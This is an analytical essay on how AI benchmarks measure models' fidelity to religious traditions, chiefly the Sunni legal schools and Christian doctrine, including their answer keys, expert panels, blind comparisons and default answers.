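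There were only 48 questions in each language, but these differences are too large to be chance. They also don't match the models' accuracy. Without the warning, Gemini got 23% of answers wrong in Arabic and 16% in English, which hardly justifies more than four times as many refusals. Its refusals in Arabic avoided errors but left nine out of ten questions unanswered.

Elmahjub and colleagues tested nine models on IslamicLegalBench, and none declined to answer more than 4% of questions, averaged across tasks.

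### Who wrote the answer key

*IslamicMMLU* criticises FiqhQA for relying on answers generated by a single language model, which could make the test circular. GPT-4o did write the question-answer pairs, and it also translated them, took the test and marked the results. But Atif and colleagues say that people did the most important part, extracting the rulings from the encyclopedia by hand and recording each school's position, with a specialist's advice on what to include. GPT-4o wrote the questions and answers from these rulings. Native Arabic speakers then reviewed them, annotators checked the translations, and the team rewrote several questions that were too broad.

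The results also count against the charge. If GPT-4o had supplied the rulings from memory, it should have matched the key far more often than 28% of the time in Arabic, the language in which it wrote the pairs.

GPT-4o's role as judge is more worrying, since it might favour answers phrased like its own. To check the marking, two people scored 48 of the English answers and two scored 48 of the Arabic ones. GPT-4o's agreement with them, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.77 in English and 0.68 in Arabic, slightly below their agreement with each other, which was 0.82 and 0.69. Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Atif and colleagues tried as an alternative judge, agreed with them less, at 0.73 and 0.46. A small bias could still explain GPT-4o's five-point lead over Gemini in English, but it would not explain why every model made so many mistakes.

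*IslamicMMLU* is open to the same criticism. Three OpenAI models extracted the rulings from al-Jaziri's book, a fourth checked them against the text, and one of the original three drafted the questions. Google's models took the top three places overall, so any advantage this gave OpenAI's models was not enough to put them first.

A professor of comparative jurisprudence at Al-Azhar University in Cairo then reviewed 213 of the legal questions. The professor approved 207, asked for minor revisions to three and rejected three, two of which assigned a ruling to the wrong school. The third lacked enough support in the source. At that rate, about 30 of the 3,200 questions that count towards the law score would name the wrong school, though a sample this small can't rule out a figure near 100. (The other 800 name no school and have no single right answer.)

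A professor of Islamic law read all 38 books for Elmahjub and colleagues and extracted 271 question-answer pairs, which the team expanded into the full test under the professor's supervision. Even so, one of the team's examples looks doubtful. It asks which conditions Abu Hanifa set for a *salam* contract, according to al-Quduri's manual, an eleventh-century Hanafi text. In this contract, a buyer pays now for goods that the seller will deliver later. The reference answer lists six conditions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost marks for also mentioning the place of delivery and the availability of the goods, which the reference answer leaves out.

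Both may be genuine Hanafi conditions. Hanafi law requires the goods to remain available in the market, and islam.wiki, an online encyclopedia and a weak source, includes an agreed place of delivery among the conditions al-Quduri states. If it is right, the test marked a correct statement as an invention. Two experts in Islamic law who marked a sample of 140 answers agreed fairly well, with a kappa of 0.73 (another measure of agreement that corrects for chance). Their agreement would not reveal a mistake of this kind, because both compared the answers with the same key.

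### Telling the schools apart

A multiple-choice test can check for confusion between schools by using other schools' rulings as the wrong options. In one *IslamicMMLU* question, the model must identify the Shafi'i position on performing the five daily prayers in congregation. The right answer is that it is a communal obligation, meaning that if enough people do it, the rest are excused. The wrong options include the Maliki position, that it is recommended, and the Hanbali position, that it is an obligation for each individual. A model with only general information about Muslim jurists' views on congregational prayer would have to guess.

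The test has 820 questions that ask for a named school's ruling. Some of the wrong options in these questions are plausible variations rather than rulings from other schools. The other scored legal questions ask models to combine several rules, classify the parts of an act of worship, or compare the schools.

Gemini 3 Flash had the best law score of the 26 models, 89.1%, and scored between 87% and 92% on each school. GPT-3.5 had the worst, 45.2%, compared with 25% for guessing. *IslamicMMLU* does not report how often models chose a ruling from the wrong school. This would be easy to measure, because a wrong choice often shows which school's ruling the model gave instead. Researchers could see whether models answer questions about the Maliki school with Hanafi rulings more often than the reverse.

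Comparing the schools was the hardest task for the top model, Gemini 3 Flash. The text of *IslamicMMLU* gives its score as 76.7%, but the detailed results show 80.0%, with three other models at 82.9%. Nearly all the detailed scores for this task are exact multiples of 1/35, so they probably cover only about 35 of the 780 comparative questions, which would make the difference between 80.0% and 82.9% a single question.

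Some comparative questions may also be easy to guess. One asks how the schools disagree about shortening prayers on a journey. Three options say that the schools differ only about timing, that only the Hanafis permit shortening, and that the schools differ only about which prayers to shorten. The fourth lists three legal classifications of the practice. A model could pick the fourth because it is the most detailed, without knowing which school holds which view.

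A model's score on questions about the Quran was a poor predictor of its score on law. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 94.6% on the Quran and 72.7% on law, while Meta's Llama 4 Scout scored 43.3% on the Quran and 70.6% on law. The Quran questions cover facts such as which chapter a verse comes from or how many verses a chapter has, which a model can learn from one fixed text that is widely available online. Legal questions require it to keep several answers to the same question separate.

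Elmahjub and colleagues tested for confusion with 51 questions that contained false premises about schools, authors, dates or legal conditions. One asked what was typically Maliki about *Bada'i' al-Sana'i'*, a major Hanafi work, and weaker models responded with a Maliki analysis. With worked examples in the prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each accepted four of the false premises, while GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, accepted 44.

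Tests based on consensus, like the Sunni scenarios in FaithfulBench, can't detect this confusion. *IslamTrust*, by Abderraouf Lahmar and colleagues (2025), tests models on ethical principles that the Sunni schools share. The best of the Arabic-focused models they compared scored 66.5%. Abbas, Ouzzani and colleagues later gave the test to GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro for *Fanar-Sadiq* (2026), and both scored about 95%.

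### Exact conditions and general principles

GPT-5 scored highest overall on IslamicLegalBench, at 67.65%, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, scored lowest, at 30.96%. Each overall score is the average of a model's scores on 13 kinds of task, which count equally even though one has 267 questions and another has five. If every question counted equally, GPT-5's score would be about 77%.

That average would also be misleading, because the task with 267 questions mostly asks whether a particular book discusses a particular concept. Llama 3.1 8B got 98% of these right, more than GPT-5, probably because the answer is nearly always yes.

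The scores for individual tasks are more useful. GPT-5 correctly explained the reasons behind rulings 78% of the time but correctly listed the conditions for a ruling only 47% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost marks on the *salam* conditions but gave a fully correct explanation of why the same Hanafi manual forbids selling one debt for another. Elmahjub and colleagues argue that models can work out an explanation from general legal principles but have to remember a list of conditions, and few of the classical texts are in their training data. The marking probably contributes too, since a list of six conditions gives a model six chances to lose marks, while an explanation may have only two or three essential points.

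Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest hallucination rate, 19%, followed by GPT-5 with 21%. Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-120B were both above 55%. The judge counted all incorrect answers as hallucinations, whether or not they were made up, along with partly correct answers that contained something invented. A model that gave a real Shafi'i ruling as the Hanafi one would therefore count as hallucinating, and so would a model that invented a ruling. The rates don't show how common each of these errors was.

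Adding a few worked examples to the prompt did little to improve scores, though it often helps models with unfamiliar tasks. Elmahjub and colleagues report that only two of the nine models improved by more than one percentage point, but their detailed results show that four did. Three others got worse by more than a point, and the average change was about 0.1 points. GPT-5's gain of 2.2 points came entirely from two more correct answers on the five-question task that asks models to compare schools. Its average on the other 12 tasks fell slightly. The examples also made models slightly more likely to accept false premises (41%, up from 37%).

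Elmahjub and colleagues conclude that the models lack the necessary knowledge and that developers need to train them on far more Islamic legal texts. The diagnosis is plausible, since an example about one contract doesn't give a model the conditions for another. But a model can also get that knowledge by looking rulings up. Abbas and colleagues built a system that searches Islamic sources before answering. It scored 65% on a test of open questions about Islam, compared with 48% for the Fanar model by itself.

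### What a correct choice leaves unknown

*IslamicMMLU* acknowledges that a model that can pick the right ruling from four options may not be able to produce it unprompted. GPT-4o got 78.5% of that test's legal questions right, but only 28% of its Arabic answers on FiqhQA were fully correct. Another 53% were partly correct, so about 81% were at least partly correct. The tests use different books and questions, but these results would fit a model that can state a school's positions roughly but often not exactly.

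Newer models show a similar gap. Gemini 3 Pro scored 96% on IslamTrust but only 57% and 67% on two tests with open questions. *From RAG to Agentic RAG for Faithful Islamic Question Answering* (2026) describes the first of these, IslamicFaithQA, which uses open questions to measure invented answers and refusals directly. Each question has one reference answer, although according to the paper, many Islamic questions have several valid answers across the schools. A model could therefore lose marks for giving a different school's view when the question didn't specify a school.

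Multiple choice can also make a system look worse than it is. Abbas and colleagues built a system that calculates inheritance shares with fixed rules. It scored 72% on a multiple-choice inheritance test, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 94.5%. They suspect that their system sometimes calculated the right shares but chose the wrong option.

A key with one answer per school also leaves out disagreements within the school. Hanafi books record many disputes between Abu Hanifa and his student Abu Yusuf. Elmahjub and colleagues' sample question for comparing schools is about one of these disputes, so it compares two Hanafis rather than two schools. *IslamicMMLU* acknowledges that relying on al-Jaziri's book limits its coverage of minority opinions, regional differences and recent legal reasoning. A model would lose the mark for choosing a minority Hanafi opinion, but would get full credit for choosing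 the majority opinion even if it wrongly treated that opinion as unanimous.

Living jurists can also disagree with their school's classical texts. Classical Hanafi law generally made the wife of a missing man wait until he would have died of old age before she could remarry. In the early 1930s, the Indian Hanafi scholar Ashraf Ali Thanawi endorsed the Maliki rule, which allows a court to end the marriage after a much shorter wait. Many Hanafi muftis in South Asia now follow him. If a test asked for the Hanafi position and listed the Maliki rule as a wrong option, a model could be marked wrong for giving the answer a Hanafi woman in India would probably get from her own mufti.

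## Expert panels and blind comparisons

People who know a tradition can say how its members apply its books today. A Hanafi mufti in India, for example, could explain how Hanafis there apply them to cases of missing husbands. Such people can also notice faults that are hard to list in advance, such as a misplaced emphasis. Researchers have asked them either to score a model's answers against a written standard or to read answers without knowing who wrote them and try to pick out the real adherent's.

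### Seven scholars grade seven models

The Gospel Coalition, an American network of evangelical churches, mostly Reformed in theology, scored AI answers about Christianity in its *AI Christian Benchmark* (2025). Michael Graham, who leads the project, chose seven of the questions about the religion that people have most often typed into Google: who Jesus is, what the gospel is, whether God exists, why God allows suffering, whether Jesus rose from the dead, whether he was a real person, and whether the Bible is reliable. The team put them to the free versions of seven AI products without any further context, and seven scholars graded the answers by hand.

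The scholars edited a separate rubric for each question. The Gospel Coalition doesn't print the rubrics, but it explains two thresholds on the 100-point scale. A score of 65 or more means an answer broadly reflects the Christianity of the Nicene Creed. A score of 80 or more means it also reflects the "gospel-centrality" of The Gospel Coalition's founding documents and of the historic Protestant confessions.

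Graham's summary of the *AI Christian Benchmark* gives the overall scores:

| Product | Score | Where its answers led readers, according to Graham |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 64 | Toward Christianity |
| Perplexity | 64 | Toward Christianity |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61 | "All sides" |
| GPT-4o | 59 | "All sides" |
| Grok 4 | 52 | Away from Christianity |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 50 | Away from Christianity |
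| Llama 3.7 | 40 | Away from Christianity |

No product averaged 65, the benchmark's threshold for Nicene Christianity, though the leaders came close. Yet The Gospel Coalition describes both leaders' answers as consistent with the creed, with few qualifications, and Gemini's as fairly consistent. It criticises Gemini and GPT-4o mostly for presenting the Christian answer alongside Muslim, Jewish and sceptical ones.

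The score therefore seems to combine the accuracy of the Christian material with how much of the answer it takes up. One sample answer from GPT-4o to "Who is Jesus?" describes the Christian beliefs that he is fully divine and fully human and that his death was a sacrifice for sin. Few theologians would object to this summary of Christian belief. The answer then gives the views of Muslims, historians and Jews. A test of fidelity would need to score the Christian paragraph separately.

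None of the seven questions asks for the Christian view, so the scores, like those on Gloo's benchmark, are weak evidence of what the models know about Christianity. The Gospel Coalition itself says every product could score 100 if the user asked for answers consistent with the Nicene Creed and a particular tradition.

The Gospel Coalition also argues that the developers' alignment work must explain the differences, because the products share similar technology and training data. It takes near-identical opening sentences as a sign of human interference. Alignment work may explain part of the gap, but the products also differed in other ways. The DeepSeek entry was a small model that combined work by DeepSeek and Alibaba, Perplexity searches the web and uses several companies' models, and Grok often cites posts from X and Reddit. A model can also repeat an opening sentence simply because it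 has learned to give that sentence a high probability. In slides for the G20 Interfaith Forum, Graham counts human input in 32 of 36 alignment methods, but human input to a method doesn't show that anyone scripted an answer about Jesus.

Graham's team has not described the results consistently. The Gospel Coalition's *Can You Rely on AI for Theology?* puts DeepSeek first "by a big margin", although DeepSeek tied with Perplexity. The same article groups Claude with the "all sides" products, but the original report classed it as leading readers away from Christianity. Graham's 2026 slides likewise count two products that nudge readers away instead of three. The answers hadn't changed, so it was evidently hard to distinguish balance from discouragement.

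### Forty-six models in 2026

*Benchmark Chrétien de l'IA 2026* (Graham and Noble, 2026), the French version of the second edition, covers 46 models. It supplements the theological questions with sections on ethics, Bible knowledge and emotional attachment. According to Graham, in a webinar reported in *AI and Benchmarks* (Wadsworth, 2026), the ethics section has 100 scenarios based on the Ten Commandments.

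Graham and Noble asked AI models ethical questions with and without a mention of Christianity. For example, they asked whether adultery is wrong if one's spouse fully agrees to it, and then asked the same question with "in Christianity" added. The average ethics score across the models was 2.3 out of 5 without the mention and 3.9 with it.

The added words turn a moral question into an attribution question, so the 3.9 is much better evidence of fidelity than the 2.3. Graham and Noble say they don't expect secular companies' models to give Christian answers unless someone asks for them. The increase suggests that most of the models had learned a good deal of Christian ethics that was missing from their answers without the added words.

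An average of 3.9 is well below full marks, so the earlier claim that context can produce a perfect score looks optimistic, though that claim was about theology. Some of the shortfall may come from the models and some from the standard, because Christians disagree about what several commandments require. Reformed Christians have usually read the ban on graven images as covering pictures of Jesus, while Orthodox Christians pray before icons of him. A model asked whether such pictures are wrong "in Christianity" could lose marks for an answer that an Orthodox priest would approve. Graham and Noble report that scores varied enormously between commandments. Comparing those scores with the points on which churches disagree would help separate the two causes.

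The second edition also reports that Chinese models no longer outperform those from Silicon Valley on theology. Their lead in 2025 had consisted of one small model that tied with Perplexity, an American product. That single tie was weak evidence for The Gospel Coalition's suggestion that DeepSeek did well because its developers intervened less in religious answers. Even in 2025, Llama 4 did much better in early tests than the Meta model that had placed last.

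The larger test probably required a different way of grading, because 46 models answering all 100 scenarios in both forms would produce 9,200 answers before any repeats. In 2025 The Gospel Coalition listed hand-grading among the benchmark's main weaknesses because it limited the sample. It planned to have models grade later answers against rubrics written by people. Scholars would still set the standard under that plan, but they would no longer read most of the answers.

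### A panel from one wing

The Gospel Coalition calls its seven graders a diverse group. They include a classicist, a New Testament scholar and several theologians, and they work in Britain and the United States, but their churches and employers are much less varied. Hans Madueme is an elder in the Presbyterian Church in America, Mary Hannah works for a Presbyterian church in Memphis, and Michael Kruger teaches at Reformed Theological Seminary. Gavin Ortlund wrote *What It Means to Be Protestant*. Uche Anizor teaches at Biola, an evangelical university, and Peter Williams leads Tyndale House, a centre for biblical research in Cambridge. Nadya Williams edits books for *Mere Orthodoxy*, a Protestant magazine. None of their biographies mentions a post in a Catholic, Orthodox or Pentecostal institution.

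This hardly matters for some of the seven questions. A Catholic bishop and a Presbyterian elder would both say that Jesus was a real person and that he rose from the dead. They would differ more on "What is the gospel?" Protestant confessions teach that people are justified by faith alone, a formula the Catholic Church rejected in the sixteenth century, and a Catholic would probably also mention baptism and the Church. A model that gave the Catholic account correctly could satisfy the Nicene Creed and reach 65, but presumably not 80, because the higher scores require agreement with Protestant documents. The scale therefore measures something close to common Christianity at the lower end and evangelical Protestantism at the upper end.

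Graders from the same wing of a tradition may also agree too easily. The Gospel Coalition reports no measure of rater agreement, such as Krippendorff's alpha, and does not say whether several graders scored each answer or how it settled their disagreements. Even high agreement would not show that Catholics accept the grading standard.

Other groups have recruited more widely. According to Gloo's *Flourishing AI Initiative* (2025), theologians, pastors, psychologists and ethicists advised on the company's Christian benchmark, although judge models scored the answers. Deseret News (2026) describes a consortium that includes researchers from Baylor (Baptist), Brigham Young (Latter-day Saint), Notre Dame (Catholic) and Yeshiva (Jewish) universities. In Baylor University's *Baylor Joins Multi-University Consortium to Launch First Cross-Faith AI Benchmark*, the ethicist Paul Martens says Baylor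 wants AI to represent the university's own faith accurately and expects the same accuracy for other faiths. One of the consortium's early studies used about 1,300 questions on the Latter-day Saint tradition and found that newer versions of a model sometimes did much worse than older ones.

A broad panel creates a new problem if all its members score the same answers. Suppose a model explains the Catholic view of the Eucharist well, and a Catholic grader gives it 95 while a Baptist, judging by Baptist doctrine, gives it 55. The average of 75 reflects neither tradition's judgment. It would make more sense for Catholics to grade answers about Catholicism and Baptists to grade answers about the Baptists. David Wingate, the consortium's academic lead, similarly argues that experts from each tradition should speak for it. Wadsworth reports that Wingate thinks benchmarks are harder to build for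 Buddhism and Hinduism, because these traditions contain a wide range of views and lack a clear hierarchy of doctrine.

### The case for principled pluralism

Graham thinks models should answer basic religious questions according to what he calls principled pluralism. He argues for this in The Gospel Coalition's *My Manifesto on AI and Religion*, using the question "Did Jesus rise from the dead?"

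A model could try to decide whether the resurrection happened. Graham warns Christians against wanting this, because a model that finds the resurrection probable might, by the same method, find that Muhammad or Joseph Smith was probably a true prophet. It could instead summarise what Christians, Muslims, Jews and sceptics each believe. Graham objects that this leaves too little room for each view and makes them all look equally strong. In the 2026 webinar he said each tradition usually gets 75 to 125 words, and he called the result "the illusion of religious literacy without the reality."

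Under principled pluralism, the model would first state that its answer comes from the perspective of historic Christianity. It would then spend several hundred words on the arguments Christians share, including their replies to sceptics, and finish by offering a different perspective. Graham would apply this only to basic questions on which a tradition strongly agrees. On disputed questions, the model would summarise the range of views within the tradition.

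This is good advice for questions that name a tradition. Someone who asks what Catholics believe about the resurrection doesn't need three paragraphs on other religions, and the opening statement makes clear that the model is reporting a belief. The scheme resembles steerable pluralism, except that the model often has to infer the tradition.

That inference is difficult even for the benchmark's own questions. "Does God exist?" and "Why does God allow suffering?" are not specific to one religion, and "Who is Jesus?" has a Muslim answer as well as a Christian one. If the model chose the tradition from the wording, Christianity would get most of the space whenever Jesus came up, which a Muslim user might reasonably regard as favouritism. Someone who asks whether Jesus rose from the dead may also want to know how strong the evidence is, and an answer that mentions sceptics only to refute them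 would serve that person badly.

Graham also has to say who decides what a tradition strongly agrees on. He proposes that AI companies work with leading scholars of each religion on training material, but someone would still have to choose those scholars. The Gospel Coalition has an interest in the outcome, since its benchmark appears to score answers higher when they take the form the Coalition recommends.

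### What a panel of seven can settle

Graders differ in severity, so a score depends partly on who happened to be on the panel. Suppose seven graders give the same set of answers 50, 56, 60, 64, 68, 72 and 78. The average is 64, and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the marks spread, is about 9.6. The uncertainty of the average is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of graders:

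standard error = 9.6 ÷ √7 ≈ 3.6

For a panel this small, a 95% confidence interval extends about 2.45 standard errors either way, or roughly 9 points. The panel's result would be 64, but a very large panel of similar scholars might have given anything from 55 to 73. With three graders and the same spread the margin would be about 24 points, and with 28 it would be just under 4. (The marks are invented, because The Gospel Coalition doesn't publish its graders' individual scores.)

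Comparisons between models can be more precise if the same people grade both, because a strict grader then marks both down. The precision depends on how much the gap between the models varies from grader to grader. Suppose seven graders put one model ahead of another by 3 points on average, the distance between Perplexity and Gemini, and their individual gaps have a standard deviation of 4 points. The margin of error is then about 3.7 points, so the panel can't be confident which model is better. A difference of 24 points, as between Perplexity and Llama, would exceed the margin of error under almost any plausible assumption about how much graders vary.

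The Gospel Coalition says it checked that grading more responses would have made no statistically significant difference. That check helps account for variation among a model's answers, but not among the graders. If each scholar graded only the question closest to their expertise, readers couldn't tell from the results whether a low score came from a hard question or a strict grader.

Adding graders can't correct a one-sided selection. Seven hundred evangelical scholars with the same spread of marks would let us estimate the average evangelical mark to within a point, but Catholic theologians might still mark the same answers 10 points higher or lower.

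### Passing for an adherent

A blind comparison avoids the need for a rubric. The economist Bryan Caplan proposed one in a 2011 blog post, *The Ideological Turing Test*, named after Alan Turing's test of whether a questioner can tell a machine from a person. Paul Krugman had claimed that liberals understand conservatives better than conservatives understand liberals. Caplan, a libertarian, suggested testing this by joining a chat room with five liberals who had doctorates in social science. Liberal readers would question all six for an hour and vote on which was the impostor. Krugman would do the same among libertarians. A reader who guessed at random would pick the impostor one time in six.

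The blogger Leah Libresco adapted the idea to religion the same year. Christians and atheists answered questions both sincerely and as members of the other side, and readers tried to tell which answers were sincere.

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans had already developed a similar method, the imitation game, to study expertise. A judge who belongs to a group sends written questions to two hidden people, one a real member and the other pretending to be one. After reading the replies, the judge says which is which and how confident he or she is. Collins and Evans summarise the results with an identification ratio:

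identification ratio = (correct guesses − wrong guesses) ÷ all guesses

The ratio is the number of judges who are right minus the number who are wrong, divided by the total number of judges, including those not confident enough to choose. If 12 of 20 judges are right, four are wrong and four can't decide, the ratio is (12 − 4) ÷ 20, or 0.4. A ratio near zero means the pretenders passed.

In an experiment that Collins, Evans and two colleagues published in 2006, colour-blind people were good at passing as people with normal colour vision, while people with normal vision were poor at pretending to be colour-blind. Their explanation is that colour-blind people have spent their lives among others who talk about colour. Collins and Evans call this ability interactional expertise, meaning fluency in a group's language without the ability to do what its members do. Collins took the test himself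 in gravitational-wave physics, which he had studied for decades as a sociologist. Nine researchers in the field compared his written answers with those of a real specialist. Seven couldn't tell which of the two was the specialist, and two chose Collins.

An attribution question requires something close to interactional expertise, since an outsider can answer it correctly. The game is also demanding when judges choose their own questions and can follow up on vague replies, because an impostor has to know how the tradition's ideas relate to each other.

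### The Dennett experiment

Eric Schwitzgebel, David Schwitzgebel and Anna Strasser tried a simpler blind comparison in *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023). They fine-tuned GPT-3, a model from 2020, on the writings of the American philosopher Daniel Dennett. They asked Dennett and the model ten philosophical questions and collected four answers to each from the model. They removed some outputs by mechanical rules, such as a minimum length, but did not pick out the best ones. Participants saw the five answers together and tried to identify Dennett's, so guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

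| Participants | Number | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| Experts on Dennett's work | 25 | 51% |
| Readers of philosophy blogs | 302 | 48% |
| Lay participants | 98 | about 24% |

The researchers had expected the experts to get 80% right. On two of the ten questions, the experts chose one of the model's answers more often than Dennett's own. The gap between experts and blog readers is too small to mean much, because 25 experts answering ten questions make only 250 choices, which gives a margin of error of at least six points either way. The lay participants were asked to pick the answer written by an actual human philosopher, which sounds easier, but they did little better than chance.

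The five-answer format makes the model look more convincing than it was. Experts chose Dennett's answer 51% of the time and split their wrong choices among four machine answers, which averaged about 12% each. If the experts had compared Dennett's answer with one typical machine answer, and their relative preferences had stayed the same, they would have been right about 81% of the time (51 ÷ (51 + 12)). The same calculation gives about 56% for the lay participants, compared with 50% for guessing.

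Dennett also read the model's answers. He thought most were pretty good and would have endorsed a few, but he found others nonsensical or plainly wrong about his views. His verdict is better evidence of fidelity than the hit rates, because he judged whether each answer was right.

GPT-3 is now obsolete, and nobody seems to have directly repeated the experiment with a recent model. Related experiments suggest that experts would find the task harder today. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), ChatGPT and trained writers imitated well-known authors. Expert readers preferred the human imitations when the model worked from a prompt alone. After the researchers tuned the model on an author's complete works, the experts preferred its passages, most strongly for their fidelity to the author's style.

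### Why passing is weak evidence of fidelity

A model can pass a blind comparison on style alone. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had people chat for five minutes with a human and a model and then decide which was the human. Judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when it was instructed to play a particular kind of young internet user, and 36% of the time when it wasn't. The model had the same knowledge in both cases. Judges could likewise be fooled by a model that sounds like a Maliki jurist but gives the Shafi'i ruling. They could also fail an accurate model because it writes in bullet points.

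Short answers give judges less evidence of a model's accuracy. If a model makes one doctrinal mistake every 400 words on average, scattered at random, 83% of its 75-word answers will contain no mistakes, compared with only 14% of its 800-word answers. A judge who reads only single paragraphs might never see the model's mistakes.

Caricature is harder to guard against, because real members may hold the same exaggerated picture of their group. In *The Moral Stereotypes of Liberals and Conservatives* (2012), Jesse Graham, Brian Nosek and Jonathan Haidt asked more than 2,000 Americans to fill in a questionnaire about moral values, either as themselves or as a typical liberal or conservative. People on both sides exaggerated the differences, even when describing their own side. An impostor who played up to the stereotype could therefore seem more authentic than a real member with mixed views.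 This may be why experts preferred the machine's imitation of Dennett on two questions, though the experiment can't show it.

A real adherent may also be wrong about the tradition. In a 2022 survey by Ligonier Ministries and Lifeway Research, 73% of American evangelicals agreed that Jesus is the first and greatest being created by God. The Nicene Creed says he was "begotten, not made". A model that imitated those respondents perfectly would pass as one of them but contradict the creed.

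Examiners could avoid some of these problems by combining the two methods. For a test of Hanafi law, they could ask several Hanafi muftis and several models the same questions, edit the answers to a common length and format, and have other Hanafi muftis score them blind and mark each error. The scores of the muftis who answered would supply a human baseline. The AI Christian Benchmark lacks one, so nobody can tell whether a score of 64 on it is worse than an ordinary pastor would get.

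## What models answer when no tradition is named

A Muslim widow who wants to remarry might ask a model whether she needs a guardian, the male relative who in most schools contracts the marriage for her. The four Sunni schools differ on this, and she hasn't said which one she follows. The model could give one school's ruling, blend several, set out the disagreement, or offer practical advice that leaves out Islamic law. Studies of such default answers have reached quite different results, partly because they allow different kinds of answer and count different things.

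### Four correct answers

The widow's question is one of the legal questions that *IslamicMMLU* draws from al-Jaziri's book. In 800 of these questions, every option is correct because each states the ruling of a different school without naming it. In the Hanafi option here, the marriage is valid, though the guardian may object. In the Maliki, Shafi'i and Hanbali options, which are worded differently, it is invalid. The model has to reply with a single letter, and its choice shows which school's ruling it gives by default.

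A model with no preference should choose each school about 25% of the time, or 200 times in 800. The chi-squared statistic measures how far the actual choices are from that:

chi-squared = the sum, over the four schools, of (times chosen − 200)² ÷ 200

A perfectly even split gives 0, and chance produces a value above 7.8 about one time in 20. Among 26 models, one or two would probably exceed 7.8 by chance. *IslamicMMLU* therefore divides the usual 5% threshold by 26, which raises the cutoff to about 14.9.

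According to the paper, only Claude Opus 4.5 still shows a statistically significant preference after the correction, with a chi-squared of 16.06. Gemini 3 Flash's choices were almost perfectly even, with a chi-squared of 0.32. GPT-5.1 chose the Hanbali ruling 35.6% of the time, and the Arabic-focused models chose the Hanafi ruling 32% to 33% of the time.

These figures can't all describe 800 answers. If they did, GPT-5.1 would have chosen the Hanbali school about 285 times, 85 more than expected, which adds 85² ÷ 200, or about 36, to its chi-squared. The other three schools would add the least if they split the remaining 515 choices equally, in which case each would fall about 28 short and add about 4. The total is therefore at least 48, three times the figure for Claude Opus 4.5. By the same calculation, a 32% share for one school gives at least 21, so the Arabic-focused models should pass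 the cutoff too.

The shares may be based on answers to fewer than 800 questions. GPT-5.1's 35.6% share would miss the cutoff if the model had answered fewer than about 250, and the paper's detailed scores for comparative questions also seem to cover only a fraction of those questions. If the shares cover all 800, several models have clear preferences and the paper understates its result.

*IslamicMMLU*'s explanation for the Hanafi preference is also wrong. It suggests that the Arabic-focused models learned from Gulf sources, and that Hanafi law predominates in the Gulf. Saudi Arabia and Qatar are historically Hanbali, Maliki law is traditional among Sunnis in Kuwait, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates, and many Omanis follow the Ibadi school, which is outside the four Sunni schools. Hanafi law predominates in Turkey, Central Asia and much of South Asia, and Ottoman rule left it with a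 large role in the courts of Egypt and the Levant. Arabic writing from Egypt and the Levant seems a more likely source of the preference, but this is a guess.

The format could also make a model appear to favour a school when it doesn't. In the widow's question, only the Hanafi answer is yes, and the other three differ mostly in wording. A model that couldn't decide between yes and no might therefore choose the Hanafi answer half the time. If 30% of the questions isolated the Hanafi ruling like this, and the model chose evenly among the four schools on the rest, it would give Hanafi rulings 32.5% of the time without favouring the school.

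### Why an even split doesn't help a Maliki

*IslamicMMLU* treats an even split among the four schools as the absence of bias, and finds that higher-scoring models tend to choose more evenly. This may reflect better knowledge of all four schools, but a model that picked answer letters at random would also choose evenly.

If the widow is a Maliki, an evenly balanced model would choose her school's ruling on about a quarter of the questions. GPT-5.1 would choose it on about 21%, assuming its other choices were evenly spread. Both rates are too low to be useful to her, although another school's ruling would sometimes give her the right practical answer because it agrees with her own school's.

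A model whose answers split evenly among the four schools may still give only one school's ruling on each question. The researchers set the models' temperature, which controls how much their answers vary, to zero, so a balanced model would tend to give the same school's ruling whenever someone repeated a question, but might switch schools on the next one. Mixing rulings in this way can produce a result that no school accepts. Hanafis allow the widow to marry without a guardian, and Malikis allow a couple to make the contract without witnesses if witnesses attest to the marriage before the couple live together. If she relied on both rulings and married with neither a guardian nor witnesses at the contract, Hanafis and Malikis would both reject the marriage.

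A fair model could also give rulings in proportion to each school's share of the world's Sunni Muslims, rather than equally. It would then give Hanafi rulings most often, because the Hanafi school has the most followers. A reply that set out the disagreement or asked the widow which school she follows would serve her better. Models may often do this in ordinary conversation, but a test that accepts only one letter as an answer can't detect it.

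### Leaving religion out

When models can answer freely, they often don't mention religion. The cross-faith university consortium, the Consortium for Evaluating Faith and Ethics in AI (CEFE-AI), measured this in one of three studies it released in May 2026. In *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026) asked 27 models 150 everyday questions, such as how to save a marriage after infidelity or whether friends may lie to each other. None was directly about religion. A model judge checked the answers for any reference to religious ideas, practices or leaders, and a single passing mention earned full marks. On average, only 8.4% of answers contained one.

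Wingate and colleagues say a model has omissive bias when it consistently leaves out a relevant perspective. To determine relevance, they asked 1,125 US adults whether they would expect an answer to each question to mention religion. According to Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith*, people expected religion in answers about grief 59% of the time, while models mentioned it 16% of the time. The figures were 55% and 10% for family and forgiveness, and 45% and 5% for ethics.

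The method exaggerates these gaps. Wingate and colleagues kept only the 150 of their 343 original questions on which people and models differed most. They had also used a language model to help gather most of the original questions from real chats, and had told it to keep only those where a strong answer would probably be incomplete without religion or spirituality. Across all 343 questions, the correlation between people's expectations and models' behaviour was only 0.257. This correlation is better evidence of a mismatch than the gaps are, because it includes the questions on which people and models were closer.

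The survey also measured something weaker than demand for religious answers, because it asked people what they would expect to hear in an imagined conversation between two ordinary people rather than what they would want from a chatbot. In their examples, Wingate and colleagues count an average rating of "maybe" as an expectation. One example is the question "How old is the universe?", which GPT-5.4 answered with about 13.8 billion years. Wingate and colleagues list creation stories among the things the answer left out. Some users would welcome them, but the answer is complete without them.

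The judge may have been stricter about what counted as religious than the "any mention" rule suggests. When someone regretted a year of mistakes, GPT-5.4 suggested talking to "a therapist, counselor, spiritual advisor, or trusted mentor". Wingate and colleagues present this answer as having no religious content, although a spiritual advisor is arguably a religious leader.

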